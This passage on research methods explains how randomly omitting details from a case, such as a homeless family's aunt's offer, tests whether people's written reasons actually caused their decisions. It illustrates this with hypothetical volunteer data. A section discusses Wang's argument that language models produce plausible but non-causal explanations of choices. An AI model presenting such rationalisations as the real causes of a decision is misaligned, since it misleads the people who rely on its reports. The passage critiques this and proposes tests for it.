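Researchers can test whether a detail changes decisions by randomly leaving it out. Nisbett and Wilson did this with a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, in which a drunk mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some of the 152 students read a version without a description of the baby's messy crib. Omitting this description changed the scene's average emotional impact by less than 0.1 on a seven-point scale. Yet 86% of the students who had read the description said it had increased the impact.

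The same test would work for the Marshes. Imagine 2,000 volunteers who all see the same table and the same 30% prediction. For each of three details in the narrative, a computer randomly decides whether each volunteer will see it, so about 1,000 people see each detail and 1,000 don't. Everyone either pays or overrides the prediction by refusing, and writes an explanation. The results might look like this:

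| Detail | Refused with it | Refused without it | Effect | Cited by those who saw it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The aunt's offer | 42% | 22% | +20 points | 50% |
| The bakery job | 32% | 32% | 0 | 40% |
| The two buses to school | 26% | 38% | −12 points | 0% |

With this many volunteers, each effect has a margin of error of about four points either way.

Volunteers often cite the aunt's offer, and it has a large effect. They cite the bakery job almost as often, perhaps writing that Ms Marsh "has work, so she'll manage", but it doesn't change the refusal rate. Nobody mentions the buses, yet reading about them makes volunteers noticeably more willing to pay, perhaps because the journey makes Ms Marsh seem like a devoted mother. A researcher who only counted themes would have ranked the bakery job second and missed the buses.

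Even the aunt's offer is not the deciding reason for everyone who cites it. Of the 1,000 volunteers who saw the offer, 420 refused to pay. Suppose 380 of them cited the offer. Among volunteers who saw no offer, about 220 in every 1,000 refused. If the offer never made anyone more willing to pay, then only about 200 people refused because of it, and at least 180 of the 380 would have refused anyway. Their stated reason may still have been real, since a person can have two reasons that are each sufficient.

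An average effect of zero can also be misleading, because the job might reassure some volunteers while the cut in hours worries just as many others. The researcher could check this by varying the job and the cut separately. The test measures effects on groups, so it can't show whether the offer persuaded a particular volunteer. To estimate that, the researcher would need the volunteer to judge dozens of families with randomly varied details, and the estimate would still be rough.

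The researcher could also give a text box to a random half of the volunteers. If the aunt's offer raised refusals by 20 points among people who had to explain themselves and by 8 points among the rest, asking for reasons would have made people rely more on the offer.

It is unclear whether anyone has run the full test on people's reliance on predictions. Chen et al. and Tao et al. collected people's reasons but did not remove individual facts from a case. Correll et al. came closer, because they randomly varied how much information people saw and coded what people wrote. But they added several charts and profiles at once, so their experiment can't show which of these affected people's decisions.

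### Explanations written by a language model

An agency could also ask a language model to explain its volunteers' overrides. The model would probably give a sensible explanation involving the aunt. In *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, Wang (2026) argues that such an explanation would not identify the cause. Wang separates predicting what someone will choose, giving a plausible reason for the choice, and explaining what produced it. A model can do the first two without the third by predicting from patterns in past choices and then adding a familiar reason.

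One check Wang suggests is to swap the outcome. The model may cite the aunt's room when told that the volunteer refused the Marshes, and the quarrels when told that the volunteer paid. If both accounts are equally convincing, their plausibility is no evidence of what caused the real decision.

An explanation must specify what it claims to explain and pass a test that a merely plausible story would fail. Wang gives the example of a model that predicts people's choices between gambles and explains them by a particular dislike of losses. Researchers could test this explanation by changing which results count as losses and checking whether people's choices shift as it implies. Similarly, they could test an explanation that cites the aunt's offer by removing that detail. A successful test would support the explanation only for the kind of decision and people tested.

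People rationalise their decisions too, so it may seem unfair to hold language models to a higher standard. Wang argues that researchers should test human reports as well. Still, the volunteer was present when the decision was made and may remember what they noticed, whereas the model is given only the case and the result, much like the observers in the job-applicant study.

Researchers could ask a language model to predict which details will change volunteers' decisions, then compare its predictions with the volunteers' own explanations. The explanations probably contain little private knowledge of what caused the decisions if they match the measured effects no better than the model's predictions do.

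### What written explanations are good for

An explanation can be useful evidence even if it doesn't give the cause of a decision. A volunteer who mentions the aunt has noticed the offer by the time they write. One who writes "the computer already knows about her aunt" reveals a false belief about the model, which the agency can correct whether or not it affected this decision. The Colorado caseworkers' comments about criminal records were useful in the same way.

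Explanations also show which reasons people consider acceptable. If many volunteers write that other families have waited longer, the agency learns that the volunteers see waiting time as a legitimate reason to refuse. It doesn't learn how many would have paid if the Marshes had waited longer. It also doesn't learn about reasons people are ashamed of, since they have little incentive to write those down.

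Explanations are a good source of ideas for researchers about which details to test, but they shouldn't be the only source, because researchers who relied on them alone wouldn't think to try some changes, such as removing the buses.

A written reason can also be judged on its merits, whatever caused the decision. The agency can check whether families with an offer like the aunt's return to the shelter less often. Ms Marsh can challenge the reason too. If she tells the programme that her aunt has withdrawn the offer, the volunteer has to reconsider or give another reason for refusing.
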